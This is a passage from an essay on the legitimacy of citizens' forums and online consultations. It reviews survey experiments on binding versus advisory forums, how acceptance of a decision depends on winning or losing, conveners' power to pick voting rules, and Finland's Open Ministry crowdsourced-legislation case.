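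A referendum on the finished text would meet much of Lafont's objection, since people who missed the consultation could still reject the result. Another answer is to leave the decision with elected politicians, who then have to defend it to voters. Lafont does see a role for citizens' forums, which can alert politicians to opinions they have overlooked or show the public what people think after studying an issue.

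Citizens who don't take part seem to lean towards Lafont's view. In *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?*, Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022) asked 2,039 Germans which of two imaginary citizens' forums they preferred. The forums differed at random in nine ways, including size, topic and whether their decisions were binding. Each person compared six pairs after watching a short video and reading arguments for and against the main features.

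People were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to choose a forum if its decisions were binding rather than recommendations. They also preferred random selection to self-selection, forums of about 500 people to smaller ones, and clear majorities (71%) to narrow ones (52%). People who were unhappy with politics were more open to binding decisions than others, but most were indifferent. *How citizens evaluate participatory processes* (Christensen, 2020) reports a similar experiment with 1,050 people in Finland. They also wanted the process to be advisory, as well as transparent and face to face.

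These results concern forums where citizens discuss an issue, so they may not hold for a website that counts votes. They also can't settle the dispute between Landemore and Lafont. If most Germans came to favour binding forums, Lafont would still say they were wrong to defer to them.

### Who chooses the rule

A convener who picks the voting rule after seeing the votes can often pick the winner. In the earlier election with eleven voters, three respectable rules produce three different winners, so a convener who prefers any one of them can cite a rule that elects it, without falsifying anything. The convener can also influence the outcome through routing and moderation, which determine what participants see.

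Announcing the rule before voting starts removes most of the convener's power to influence the outcome by choosing the rule, because the convener doesn't yet know which proposal each rule would favour. Officials can still usually guess that approval voting will favour the largest group and that a proportional rule will help smaller ones. The convener can also publish the winners under several rules. If the same proposals win under each, Riker's objection that results depend on the voting rule has little force. If the winners differ, the public learns that the result depends on the choice of rule, and lawmakers can give it less weight.

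Few people have studied this power over the choice of method. Grossi found that researchers studying digital participation almost never ask which algorithms should run the platforms, and that even scientific reviews for governments omit the question. Designers still have to define "inclusive" mathematically. Grossi argues that stating these definitions openly is the only way to build confidence in the technology, although more than one definition will be reasonable.

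Openness helps only people who can understand the formula, and Aarau's survey suggests that many voters can't. Lafont's objection could apply too, because residents who can't follow a rule have to defer to the experts who designed it.

Requiring everyone to be able to do the calculation would be too strict. Irish voters elect their parliament by single transferable vote, and many of them probably could not carry out the count. But they know what the system is for, their parties have people who can check it, and they have voted in referendums on whether to replace it. A consultation could meet a similar standard if the convener stated the rule's purpose in plain words, gave independent experts the data to repeat the count, and answered anyone who asked why a particular proposal lost.

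An elected council can adopt the voting rule by an ordinary vote, as Pruszków's council did with Equal Shares. Residents who dislike the rule know whom to blame, and a later council can repeal it. A council vote gives the rule more authority than a decision by the firm that built the website or the researchers who invented it. A convener could also ask a randomly selected panel to compare how different rules would have decided past votes and recommend one.

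### When people accept the result

People are more willing to accept decisions they like. In Goldberg and Bächtiger's experiment, a forum was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to win support if it reached the conclusion the respondent favoured, more than twice the effect of making its decisions binding. Arnesen, in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, ran two survey experiments that separated the result from the chance to influence it. People found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference.

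A real vote in Belgium had a similar effect. *The Winner Takes It All* surveyed 1,049 residents of a neighbourhood that held a referendum and a comparable one that didn't, before and after the vote. Support for the political system rose where the referendum took place, but the rise came from people on the winning side. Feeling involved or finding the procedure fair didn't explain the increase.

Werner and Marien (*Process vs. Outcome?*, 2020) think such results make participation look worse than it is because they compare losers with winners. Citizens can't all win, so the realistic alternative is for politicians to decide without them. In twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, respondents judged participatory decisions fairer than decisions by representatives alone, even when they disliked the outcome. The two findings are compatible because losing reduces acceptance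 under any procedure, but losers may resent a decision less if citizens had a part in it.

Evidence on actual crowdsourced lawmaking comes from Open Ministry, a Finnish site where citizens develop proposals for parliament. In Finland, a citizens' proposal goes to parliament if 50,000 people sign it. Almost 70,000 signed one to ban fur farming, which parliament rejected in June 2013, with 146 of the 200 members voting against it. Christensen, Karjalainen and Nurminen (2015), in *Does Crowdsourcing Legislation Increase Political Legitimacy?*, surveyed users of the site nine months before the vote and again the month after. The 421 people who answered both times rated their trust in five political institutions and groups, giving each person a total score between 0 and 50.

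| Group | People | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the proposal | 133 | −6.3 |
| Did not sign | 235 | −3.4 |
| Thought parliament handled it badly | 185 | −7.4 |
| Thought parliament handled it well | 153 | −1.5 |

Trust fell in every group, probably in part because Finland's economy was getting worse. The gap between people with good and bad opinions of the process was 5.9 points, about twice the 2.9-point gap between signers and non-signers. Christensen and colleagues conclude that users may accept defeat if they think parliament treated their proposal fairly.

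That conclusion depends on people judging the process separately from the result, which they may not do. The survey asked about parliament's handling only after the vote, when supporters of the ban had a reason to find fault with it. An experiment in Ireland suggests that many people let the result affect how they judge the process. In *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, Kern, Marien and Muradova had 2,146 people vote in three imaginary referendums, on the waiting time for divorce, the voting age and a constitutional clause on women's life in the home. After each vote, the researchers told each person that the majority had agreed or disagreed with them, choosing the answer at random.

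With each additional loss, people were less willing to accept the decision and thought less of the procedure. After three losses, they also thought less of the political system. The procedure was the same for everyone, but those who kept losing were more likely to believe it was unfair.

When a consultation decides many clauses by majority vote, the same minority may lose on all of them. A proportional rule would give that minority some places on a shortlist, and the Irish results suggest that its members would then accept the outcome more readily. Aarau's survey points the same way, since support for Equal Shares was higher among voters who got little of what they wanted.

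In the German cycling consultations, many participants came away with a better opinion of local politics, especially if they expected the municipality to take the proposals seriously and act on them. This expectation mattered more than the process itself. But participants were surveyed only after the consultations, and those who already trusted their municipality gained the most, so the expectation may partly reflect existing trust.

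On average, the most active participants, who had made many proposals, were less satisfied, probably because they had hoped for more. People who looked at the website without contributing were also less satisfied, mainly because the consultation took place only online. A convener can reduce this dissatisfaction by saying at the start how many proposals it is likely to adopt and by holding a few meetings in person.

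Gastil, in *A Theoretical Model of How Digital Platforms for Public Consultation Can Leverage Deliberation*, describes how joining a consultation might lead to better discussion, then better decisions, a responsive government and finally greater trust. Researchers had not systematically tested this sequence, and a study of participants alone can't test it, because most people bound by a law never visited the website. A convener who wants to know whether the wider public accepts the result would have to survey a random sample of residents before and after the consultation, and do the same in a similar town that didn't hold one.
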